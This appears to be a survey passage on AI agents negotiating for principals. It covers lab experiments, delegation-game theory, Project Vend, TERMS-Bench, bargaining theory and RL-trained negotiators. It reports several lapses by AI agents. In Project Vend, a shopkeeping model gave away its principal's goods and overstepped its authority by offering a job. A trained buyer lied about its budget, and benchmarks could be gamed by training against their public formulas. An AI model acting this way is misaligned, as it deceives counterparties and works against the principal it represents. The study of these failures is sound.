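A limit works as a commitment only if the other side believes it cannot change. An agent that can message its principal and get a higher limit within a minute has not committed to anything. Escalation protects the principal from misunderstandings but weakens this tactic. Secrecy weakens it too, because the seller has to know the agent's limit of 75, while the buyer still wants to hide their willingness to pay up to 100.

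Desai and Riedl think that technical tools could show a third party the limits of an agent's authority more reliably than the law of human agents does. One such tool would be a payment account that rejects any charge above 75. An agent that claims to have such a limit but doesn't is bluffing.

### What happened when people bargained through agents

Laboratory experiments give a mixed picture of how much delegation helps. People who bargain face to face in experiments waste very little of the available gain, yet real negotiations often break down. *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) attributes this difference to the fact that real negotiations usually take place between agents. In its experiments, agents wasted considerably more of the gain than principals who bargained for themselves.

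In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied who benefits from using a delegate in the *ultimatum game*, where a responder must accept or reject the proposer's division of a sum, as in STEER's $100 example. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. This cannot be Schelling's effect, because the proposers were not using the delegate to commit themselves. Unobserved delegation by the responder, however, reduced his share, which Fershtman and Gneezy attributed to a perception that his delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer.

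Theory had allowed for such an effect. Fershtman and Gneezy cite an analysis of the same game by Fershtman and Kalai (1997), who found conditions under which even unobserved delegation may change the outcome. This is unexpected because a secret instruction seems useless as a commitment when the other side cannot see it and react.

Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015), in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, found an effect in the opposite direction. In their version of the game, principals hired agents from a competitive market to make the proposal. Responders received significantly higher offers when principals had to use an agent than when principals made the proposals themselves. Choy and colleagues concluded that the outcome of delegated bargaining can depend heavily on the responder's power to refuse and on the agents' contracts.

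*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) also studied contracts, using two competing firms. Each owner could reward a manager for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. In theory, owners should choose the bonus, because a manager who wants sales will produce more and the rival should respond by producing less. Owners in the experiment rarely chose it, and they were right not to, because managers with different contracts did not behave as the theory predicted.

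Some of these effects depend on how the agent is paid, so they may not apply to a language model, which earns no commission. Others depend on what the counterparty believes about the agent and could easily carry over to software. If sellers come to think that AI agents give in easily, they will ask for more, and even a tough agent will start from a worse position.

### Control and cooperation

Two agents can each serve their own principal faithfully and still produce a poor result for both. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, analyse situations in which several people each send an agent and the agents then deal with one another. They distinguish failures of *control*, where an agent does not act as its principal would want, from failures of *cooperation*, where the agents work badly together. Either can come from a lack of *alignment*, meaning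 that the parties want different things, or a lack of *capability*, meaning that they are not competent enough. Their running example is a pair of self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a road along the beach:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the beach road | A car cannot work out which route is best |
| Cooperation | Each car wants the motorway to itself | The cars cannot plan or communicate well enough to avoid a jam |

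The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beach road 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, because it gets 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes the motorway, and 6 rather than 0 if the other takes the beach road. Both therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they took different roads, with one getting 6 and the other 2. When the passengers want the same things as their cars, the congestion is purely a failure of cooperation.

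Sourbut and colleagues define a score from 0 to 1 for each of the four cells. To compare an agent's preferences with its principal's, they put both sets of utilities on a common scale and measure the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. An agent's individual capability score shows where its result falls between the worst (0) and the best (1) it could get, given what the others do. If its possible replies are worth between 10 and 30 and it gets 25, it scores 0.75.

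Collective alignment measures how close each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about everyone's total welfare. Collective capability measures how far the agents improve on the worst result that self-interested play could give them. If the cars make no individual mistakes, their collective capability is 0 when they both take the motorway and 1 when they take different routes.

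Sourbut and colleagues then prove an upper limit on how much average welfare the principals can lose. The limit depends on how well the agents are aligned with their principals and how capable they are, both individually and as a group. It also depends on whether the agents give each principal's interests the right weight. Suppose one passenger is late for surgery and the other only wants to get home sooner. If their cars treat the two journeys as equally important, they may cooperate perfectly and still give the motorway to the passenger who needs it less.

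In simulations, the researchers held three of the scores at 0.9 and varied the fourth, using 25 random games with about ten outcomes at each step. The principals did better as each score rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited data. You can't tell how good either of two agents would be alone if you have only seen them together, which is a reason for benchmarks to test them both ways.

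The framework helps classify what goes wrong in a sale. A buyer's agent that tells the seller its principal's limit of 100 has a control problem. If two agents lose the deal because the seller's agent claims a minimum of 90 and the buyer's agent claims a maximum of 80, they have a cooperation problem, even if each did what its principal asked. But average welfare is a poor measure of how well an agent represents its principal. The price does not change the total gain, so a buyer's agent that pays 99 scores the same as one that pays 61. To measure how well the buyer was represented, a tester still needs the buyer's share of the surplus.

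Sourbut and colleagues also assume that each principal has one agent and delegates everything to it. Since only agents can act, principals in the model can't answer questions, change the mandate or call off the deal. They suggest extending the model to let principals act.

### A paired test of the two roles

A model told that it is buying a bicycle does not receive one. Its "gain" is a formula in the prompt, as in the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues. The numerical rewards and penalties that developers use in training may not give it real stakes either, since Desai and Riedl warn that reading negative feedback as pain is probably a mistake. For a benchmark, "acting for itself" can therefore mean only that the instructions describe the model as the one who gains or loses. The model follows the experimenter's instructions whether it acts for itself or for a principal, so comparing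 the two would not reveal how selfish it is.

Comparing a model's decisions as an owner and as a representative would show whether the description of its role changes them. This is useful to know because developers have to choose a description. A model has learned from a great deal of text about both roles, and it might haggle harder or more cautiously in one than in the other.

A fair comparison would use two prompts that differ as little as possible. In one, the model is buying a bicycle for itself. In the other, it represents Dana, who is buying the bicycle. In both, the buyer has a limit of 100 and gains 100 minus the price, and the tools, time limit and sellers are the same. Some sellers would have a minimum price above 100, so that the right result is no sale. For each pair of negotiations, the tester would compare the buyer's gain, the opening offer, and whether the model exceeded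 or disclosed the buyer's limit.

Because the payoffs are identical, a model that responded only to payoffs would get the same results in both roles, apart from random variation. The tester needs repeated runs to distinguish a real difference from that variation. If the gap between paired results has a standard deviation of 12, 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.6, so an average gap of 2 would be hard to explain by chance. The tester should also try several wordings, since a model may react to the name Dana or to a slightly longer prompt rather than to the role.

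The experiments with people suggest that a seller may behave differently if she knows she is dealing with a representative, which would change the buyer's results even if the model behaved the same way. For each prompt given to the model, half of the sellers should therefore believe that they face the buyer in person and half that they face an agent.

Identical payoffs also remove much of what makes acting for someone else difficult. A second set of prompts should omit a detail, such as the frame size, and let the model ask Dana about it. Doing the job well would then include asking, so behaving differently in the two roles would no longer be a sign of inconsistency.

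### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which began in 2025, provides less tidy evidence. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and talked over Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its instructions began "You are the owner of a vending machine", told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

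The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, gave away items including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claude said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

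A model trained as an assistant may favour whoever is talking to it over an absent principal. The discounts fit this hypothesis well, since a customer asked for each one and nobody was there to defend the shop's profits. Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant such requests.

The Irn-Bru episode does not fit this pattern. The customer wanted the drinks and was willing to pay for them, but Claude did not take up the offer, which helped neither the customer nor the shop. Claude also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that employees could get the same drink for free from the fridge next to it. These look more like ordinary failures to notice or act on information. Claude also had poor tools for keeping track of customers, and some employees were deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

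The prompt is another problem for the hypothesis because it cast Claude as the shop's owner. Claude was nominally acting for itself, not for an absent principal, and it was still generous with the shop's money. Without a matching shop that Claude managed for a named owner, nobody can tell whether the role made any difference.

In the second phase, Anthropic changed several things at once (*Project Vend: Phase two*, 2025). It switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It let the model see what each item had cost, gave it a system for tracking customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. It also added an AI manager named Seymour Cash to set targets and approve financial decisions. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Anthropic counted the compulsory checks among the most effective changes.

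The manager was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though Anthropic credits part of the fall in discounts to better prompts and to employees who had grown tired of asking. The manager also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The shopkeeper made these requests, so the manager was being generous to customers who had not asked it directly. That counts against the idea that only a customer's presence matters, though the shopkeeper could be seen as standing in for the customer. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared an underlying model and many blind spots.

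The shopkeeper was still careless about authority. It offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no power to hire. During a vote on the manager's name, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how his colleagues had voted, and then announced that a man called Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic still suspected that many of the problems came from training models to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

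These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to talk into a discount. The hypothesis would be easy to test with any model. The same customer could ask for the same discount in two conversations with identical instructions, one with the owner present but silent. If the model gave fewer discounts with the owner there, the owner's presence would be part of the explanation.

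## TERMS-Bench and other tests that score bargaining against a calculated best

If a test measures only the deal rate, an agent can get a perfect score by accepting every offer, even if it pays 99 for a bicycle that the seller would have sold for 60. A shopkeeper who gives a discount to everyone who asks, as Claude did in Project Vend, will likewise make plenty of sales.

Researchers can get a better measure by letting models bargain with each other and comparing their gains. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced an early test of this kind, NegotiationArena, in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024). They ran several kinds of negotiation, found little variety in the models' strategies, and studied how tactics such as feigned desperation affected the payoffs.

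When one model buys a bicycle from another for 85, we can't tell from the result whether the buyer could have paid 70, because nobody knows in advance how the selling model would have responded to other offers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, avoided this problem by replacing the second model with a program. They wrote the program's rules, so they can calculate the best way to bargain with it and measure how far each model falls short.

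### How the programmed counterparty works

In TERMS-Bench, an agent and the program bargain over the price of one item for up to ten rounds. The agent knows its role, its own reservation price and the range of allowed prices. On each turn it can make an offer, accept the program's last offer or walk away, and it can add a message.

The program has a hidden *type*, which consists of a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The type determines how it bargains. Suppose the program is selling the bicycle with a reservation price of 60, and its last price was 90. If it is neutral, has an urgency of 0.5 and faces a buyer who has been holding firm, it moves 26% of the way from 90 to 60, which lowers its price to about 82. With an urgency of 0.9, it lowers its price to about 79.

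The program also punishes buyers who give ground quickly. If the buyer has been raising its offers by 10 a round, the neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 drops its price only to about 84 and an aggressive one only to about 88. (These figures use one of the benchmark's settings and leave out a small random variation.)

A separate formula gives the chance that the program accepts an offer. The chance is higher when the program's urgency is higher, when the offer beats its limit by more, and when the deadline is closer. The neutral seller accepts 75 about half the time in the first round and about 80% of the time in the tenth. It never accepts less than its limit of 60, and from the fifth round on, it may walk out if the agent offers less than that.

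Once the program has chosen its action, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes a message to go with it. The message can sound friendly, firm or threatening, but GPT-5.2 cannot change the price or the decision.

Zhang and colleagues run the test in three *regimes*. In the first, the two limits overlap, so a deal is possible. The second has the same prices but a program in more of a hurry. In the third, the seller's limit is above the buyer's, so the agent should leave without a deal. Within each regime, the program comes in six behavioural families. Four of them combine two settings:

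| | Messages give clues to its stance | Messages give no clues |
|---|---|---|
| Prices depend mainly on its type | Candid | Taciturn |
| Prices react strongly to the agent's recent offers | Expressive | Strategic |

The Stochastic family adds a lot of random noise to both prices and messages. The Adversarial family is aggressive 80% of the time and applies pressure in every message. Each agent plays 1,800 negotiations, 100 for every combination of regime and family, and is the buyer in half of them. Every agent gets the same situations.

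The researchers report results separately on four *diagnostic axes*. The first is the surplus share, with failed deals counted as zero. The second is whether the agent makes deals when and only when they are worthwhile. The third is how accurately it guesses the program's type, and the fourth is whether it keeps to the rules, including its own reservation price.

### Calculating the best strategy

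The *reference policy* is the strategy that would earn the most on average against the program. Zhang and colleagues calculate it by backward induction.

Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 reaches the tenth round and somehow knows that the seller is neutral, has an urgency of 0.5 and has a limit of 60. An offer of 60 has about a 62% chance of being accepted and would gain the buyer 40, so it is worth about 25 on average. A higher offer is more likely to be accepted, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gain. The buyer should therefore accept the seller's last price if it is below about 75, and otherwise offer 60. Once the researchers know what the tenth round is worth, they can work out the best action in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

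In the actual test, the reference policy is not given the program's type. It assigns a probability to each type and updates these probabilities after every price and message. A walkout, for example, rules out every type that would have gained from the agent's last offer, because the program walks out only on offers worse than its limit.

The comparison favours the reference policy, which uses the program's exact formulas and receives the tone of each message as a label, such as "pressure". A model has to judge the tone from the words. A model that scores 75% has won three-quarters of what a player with this extra information would have won.

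### How 13 models did

The agents were leading systems from the first half of 2026, except for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The last row of the table shows a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Surplus share, failed deals counted as zero | Deal rate when a deal was possible | Result as a share of the reference policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
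| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 66.7% |
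| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 22.2% |
| 30% rule | 38.7% | 99.9% | 42.7% |

The 30% rule tied for the highest deal rate but won a much smaller share than any of the 2026 models. GLM-5.1 had the lowest deal rate of those models and the second-highest share. The shares have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the top two are effectively tied. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a rule that won 27.3% by giving up only 1% of the distance at a time.

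In the negotiations where no deal was worthwhile, Qwen3.6-Plus made one bad agreement and the other 12 models made none. The 2025 models in the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues did worse, though they had to sell to o3, which was unusually good at getting opponents to sell at a loss. Three of the newer models still broke a rule in 1% to 2% of their negotiations, for example by making an offer beyond their own limit.

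All 13 models won less surplus when the program's messages contained real clues. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each lost about 6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 lost about 1. For nine of the models, the loss was too large to attribute to chance. A perfect player could have ignored the messages and lost nothing, because the Candid and Taciturn families use the same pricing rules, as do Expressive and Strategic. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that threatening ones disrupted their bargaining.

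Better information about the opponent did not help much either. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate guesses about the program's type but came ninth on surplus. When the researchers gave some models the calculated probabilities that the reference policy uses, Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of its gap to that policy. It now had nearly the same information about the type as the reference policy, so most of the gap must have come from bargaining badly when unsure.

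When told the program's actual type, Opus 4.7 did better than the reference policy, which still had to infer the type. GPT-4o-mini could not use even that information, and 98% of its gap remained.

To see whether the ranking depended on artificial prices, the researchers retested 11 of the models with products and price histories from Amazon. The order changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the gap between strong and weak models widened. In a typical Amazon case, prices acceptable to both sides covered only about 1% of the allowed range, compared with about 25% in the main test. Qwen3.6-Plus lost about 11 points and Kimi K2.6 about 10. The order changed more in the hardest fifth of the main test's negotiations, where Claude Opus 4.6 won only 45% of the surplus and fell to fifth place.

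The benchmark can also express results as a shop's profit. In 192 purchasing situations, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule, but missed 29% of the available profit. In another version, described on the TERMS-Bench website, the agent starts with $100 and makes 50 purchases in a row, so a string of bad deals can bankrupt it. The five best models finished with between $380 and $443 on average, while GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its runs. Each model had only four runs, which is too few for a reliable ranking.

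### When both sides choose their strategy

The reference policy works because the program never changes its rules. If the opponent can also choose how to bargain, the best strategy for each side depends on the other's, and theorists look for an equilibrium instead. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) gives the standard example, in which two parties take turns proposing how to split a surplus and each lose something by waiting.

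Suppose the buyer and the seller know each other's limits, and a gain in the next round is worth d times the same gain now. Every round looks the same to the person about to make a proposal, so let x be the share that the proposer gets. If the seller refuses the buyer's offer, she becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth dx to her now. The buyer therefore has to offer her dx, and he keeps 1 − dx. Since his share is also x, we have x = 1 − dx, which gives:

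x = 1/(1 + d)

If d is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% of the surplus of 40, or 21. A buyer who goes first offers about 79, and the seller accepts at once because her gain of about 19 equals what she could expect from refusing. If the seller goes first, the price is about 81. The advantage of going first grows when delay shrinks the surplus more. With d at 0.5, the first proposer gets two-thirds of the surplus, or about 27. As d approaches 1, the split approaches half each and the price approaches the Nash price of 80.

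Patience matters even more when the two sides differ in it. If d is 0.9 for the buyer and 0.8 for the seller, by the same reasoning a buyer who goes first should get about 71% of the surplus, at a price of about 71. The theory predicts both the price and an immediate agreement, so a tester can compare an agent's behaviour with each.

### Which failed deals count as mistakes

Rubinstein's bargainers never fail to agree, because each knows the other's limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when the limits are private, independent and drawn from overlapping ranges, no voluntary and unsubsidised procedure can get self-interested parties to carry out every worthwhile trade. How many trades must fail depends on the ranges. They showed that if each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above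 the seller's. A seller with a limit of 60 would therefore sell the bicycle to a buyer with a limit of 100 but not to one with a limit of 80. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

A tester should therefore look at how much surplus was available in the deals an agent misses. Missing a surplus of 10 may be unavoidable when bargaining firmly, but an agent that often misses a surplus of 60 is probably doing something wrong. The theorem doesn't justify missed deals when the ranges don't overlap. If the seller's limit is always between 40 and 60 and the buyer's is always between 80 and 100, a fixed price of 70 would secure every trade.

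The theorem also gives a reason to be suspicious of very high deal rates between two language models. It applies to parties who each look after their own interests, so two models that nearly always agree may do so because one reveals more about its limit than it should.

### Supply-chain contracts

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested language models in a game where a supplier and a buyer negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is. They compared the models with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* that other researchers had worked out in 2015. In such an equilibrium, each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly as it sees what the other side does.

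Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations against each other or against copies of themselves. Their prompts explained the payoffs, the probabilities and the cost of delay, but not which contract to offer or how to learn from the other side's offers.

The models agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and, before any loss from delay, captured 95.4% of the greatest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Under the game's rules, this delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the greatest possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. For example, if a deal loses 10% of its value with each additional round, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first.

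This loss comes partly from the rules, since a few more messages between two programs may take only seconds. Liang and Xu describe the cost of delay as a stress test, not an estimate of what waiting really costs. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest, 3.25 against 2.75, and found better contracts, capturing 98.9% of the possible surplus before the cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest.

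More seriously, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. For weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check before signing, which would prevent these losses.

The split of the surplus depended more on which company made the model than on how capable it was. When models played copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' models, Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller, keeping 27% of the surplus. Communication also affected the split. When GPT-5-mini and its copy could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

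Patience influenced the split most, as Rubinstein's theory would suggest. The patience levels stated in the prompts explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can choose this setting. A buyer who needs the goods urgently can tell its agent to bargain as if there were plenty of time. In the experiment, however, each side knew the other's patience level. For this to work on a real supplier, the supplier would have to believe that the buyer could wait, and Schelling's buyer has the same difficulty with his announced limit.

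### Tactics in the bilateral-trade tournament

Bergemann and colleagues compared five frontier models of 2025 with each other in 15,000 negotiations, without calculating a best strategy. The comparison shows which styles of haggling went with good results. OpenAI's o3 had both the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate, as a buyer and as a seller, although one might expect a tough bargainer to win more from each deal but lose more deals. With failed deals counted as zero, o3 won 46.3% of the surplus as a buyer and 73.6% as a seller.

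o3's tactics depended on its role. As a seller, it started very high and then came down faster than any other model, giving up 55% of its remaining margin in each round. As a buyer, it gave ground more slowly than any other model, at 47% a round. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave up 67% a round as a buyer, stopped soonest and won only 21.0% of the surplus. It did especially badly on cheap goods, where the two limits are close together and leave little room for error. Its share was 17% for the fifth of items where its limit was lowest and 30% for the fifth where it was highest. o3's share stayed between 44% and 50% across all five groups.

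With only five models, the tournament cannot separate the effect of a high opening price from o3's other differences. It also does not show how much better o3 could have done. The seller names the first price in this format, so 46.3% might be close to the most a buyer can get, or far below it. Testing against a programmed seller with a reference policy would show which.

### Training a model to haggle

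If a program can calculate how good a deal is, developers can also use that number as a reward in *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the behaviour that earned the highest rewards more likely.

Bergemann and colleagues tried this with two small Qwen models. Training the models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations first roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but reversed some of the gain in surplus. The researchers attributed this to their reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

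Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had more success. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as a buyer. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, which the system prevented from selling below cost. When a worthwhile deal was possible, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus. Buying the bicycle for 70, for instance, would earn 0.75. Failing to agree earned zero, and buying when no deal was worthwhile earned a negative reward. If the buyer offered more than its budget, the negotiation ended with a reward of −1.

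The model went through four phases. It first learned to open with much lower offers, and then went so low that sellers walked away and the deal rate collapsed. Next it raised its opening offers and the deal rate recovered. In the last phase its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion. Or the model may have learned what this particular seller would give in to.

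They then tested it on 128 new products, with four negotiations for each. Their main measure of how hard a buyer bargains is the *bargained ratio*, the buyer's average share of the surplus in the deals it reaches. The trained buyer's ratio was 0.84, compared with 0.44 for GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting and 0.24 for the same Qwen model before training. At these ratios, the trained buyer would pay about 66 for the bicycle and GPT-5.4 would pay about 82. Both closed about 92% of the possible deals, so the trained buyer did not get its higher ratio by closing only the easiest ones.

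The trained buyer's skill carried over only partly to a different opponent. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, still more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller. But the trained buyer closed only 75.0% of the possible deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91.4%, so somebody who really needed the item might prefer GPT-5.4.

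Liu and colleagues also changed the original seller's instructions to make it beg, insult the buyer or refuse to budge. The trained buyer beat GPT-5.4 in all three cases, with average rewards of 0.70 against 0.38 for the begging seller, 0.50 against 0.13 for the insulting one and 0.12 against roughly zero for the stubborn one. These tests show that it could cope with unfamiliar behaviour, but the seller model was the same.

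The choice of seller may have made the trained buyer's results look better. Liang and Xu found that other Qwen models tend to leave a large share of the surplus to the buyer. The result against GPT-5.4 is therefore a better guide to how the buyer would do elsewhere, but it covers only one other model.

The reward also did not depend on honesty. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but told the seller that it could not go above $30, and it got the product for $30. A user might be happy with the price and still not want an agent that lies, so training for delegated tasks, the subject of SocialReasoning-Bench, has to account for more than the price.

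### Is equilibrium the wrong standard?

Equilibrium strategies assume a rational opponent, but many opponents aren't rational. A buyer who follows Rubinstein's solution offers about 79 for the bicycle, although an inexperienced seller might have taken 65. A stubborn seller might refuse anything below 85, in which case a buyer who insists on 79 gets nothing. Since language models also depart from equilibrium, it seems odd to mark an agent down for departing from it when that earns its principal more.

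This objection applies only to the predicted split and timing, which depend on both sides playing the equilibrium. A buyer who gets more than the equilibrium share, for example, has not made an error. The objection does not affect Liang and Xu's figures on efficiency and loss-making contracts. Signing a contract that loses money is a mistake whether or not the opponent is rational. The greatest possible surplus is the same whoever is bargaining, so an agreement that produces less is wasteful.

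TERMS-Bench avoids the problem altogether because its reference policy is the best reply to the opponent the agent actually faces. If that opponent, a program, gives in too easily, the reference policy exploits this, and an agent that doesn't loses points. Zhang and colleagues say that the policy is optimal only for their simulator, and they don't claim that it is the best way to negotiate with people.

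The weakness of this approach is that the standard can be no better than the program that plays the seller. In the last round, the neutral seller accepts an offer of exactly 60 about 62% of the time, although it gains nothing from the sale. A human seller might refuse it out of annoyance after nine rounds of haggling. Zhang and colleagues based the program's behaviour on research into human bargaining, but they have not yet checked whether the models that do best against it also do best against people.

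The formulas are also public, so a developer could train a model against them, much as Liu and colleagues trained theirs against one seller. The model's score could then improve far more than its bargaining against other opponents. Testers could reduce this risk by keeping some of the program's settings secret, or by using tournaments with changing opponents, such as the one run at MIT.

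## The MIT tournament of negotiating agents

In February 2025, researchers at MIT ran a competition in which people around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and the agents bargained with each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 180,098 negotiations. The researchers took the idea from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the 1980s invited experts to submit strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them against one another.

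The tournament had 278 participants. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. The entrants then saw how their agents had done and could rewrite their instructions. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of an employment contract. Each entrant had to write a single set of instructions that would work in any role. Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once on each side, so nobody could do well by drawing easy opponents.

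All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, the small 2024 model that came last in TERMS-Bench. The researchers told it to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to follow the entrant's instructions instead. The tournament therefore compares instructions, although the choice of model may matter more than the instructions, as it did in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026).

Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created with the other side, the impression they left on the counterparty, and the number of messages they needed. In the chair scenario, the seller could get $40 from a store and the buyer could get a similar chair for $120, so the surplus was $80. A seller who sold for $90 claimed $50 of it, and an agent that made no deal claimed nothing.

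Every pair played both roles, so the average agent would have claimed $40 if all the negotiations had succeeded. The actual average was $27.64 because nearly a third of the negotiations failed. The best agent averaged $49.13 and the worst $9.80. Some of the deals were mistakes. One buyer mentioned the store's price of $120 and then agreed to pay $126, with a small cushion included. This counted as a deal and gave the seller more than the entire surplus.

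### One price or several issues

Negotiation researchers call bargaining over a single price *distributive*, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining is *integrative* when it covers several issues that the two sides value differently, so they can increase the total gain by trading one issue for another.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord have agreed on the rent but not on the move-in date or the length of the lease. The tenant cares more about the date. Moving in on the 1st is worth 60 points to him and moving in on the 31st is worth nothing, while a 6-month lease is worth 20 points and an 18-month lease nothing. The landlord cares more about the length. An 18-month lease is worth 60 points to her and a 6-month lease nothing, while a move-in date of the 31st is worth 20 points and the 1st nothing. On either issue, a term halfway between the two extremes gives each of them half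 of their maximum points for that issue.

| Agreement | Tenant | Landlord | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in on the 16th, 12-month lease | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Move in on the 1st, 18-month lease | 60 | 60 | 120 |

If each side gives way on the issue it cares about less, both do better than if they took the seemingly fair option of meeting in the middle on both issues. To find this trade, they have to learn something about each other's priorities. A tenant could therefore benefit from telling the landlord that the date matters most to him, whereas a chair buyer who reveals the most he would pay usually just helps the seller.

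The tournament is a weaker test of this skill than its scoring suggests. In the employment scenario, the two sides' combined score averaged about 4,300 points when they made a deal, with a standard deviation of only about 90. Without a deal, each side got 500 points, or 1,000 together. An agent's score for creating value therefore depended almost entirely on how often it reached agreement. The rental scenario was similar, though its deals, worth about 5,500 points in total, varied somewhat more.

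Some agents may still have missed out on a deal because they failed to discuss all the terms. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas, who entered the competition, gives this as a common reason for negotiations to break down.

### Warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth means being friendly and sympathetic and showing that one understands the other side's needs. Dominance means being assertive or forceful about one's own needs. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the instructions, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

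An agent can score high on both warmth and dominance. An entry called "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use whatever it learned to get the best possible deal. It scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. "The Art of the Deal", which was supposed to win by ruthless tactics, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

The researchers then estimated how results changed with each rating while holding the other constant. The table uses their estimates to show the change in value claimed associated with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance. "Unclear" means the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

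| Scenario | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | unclear | unclear |
| Chair | +$3 | unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | unclear | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | unclear | unclear |

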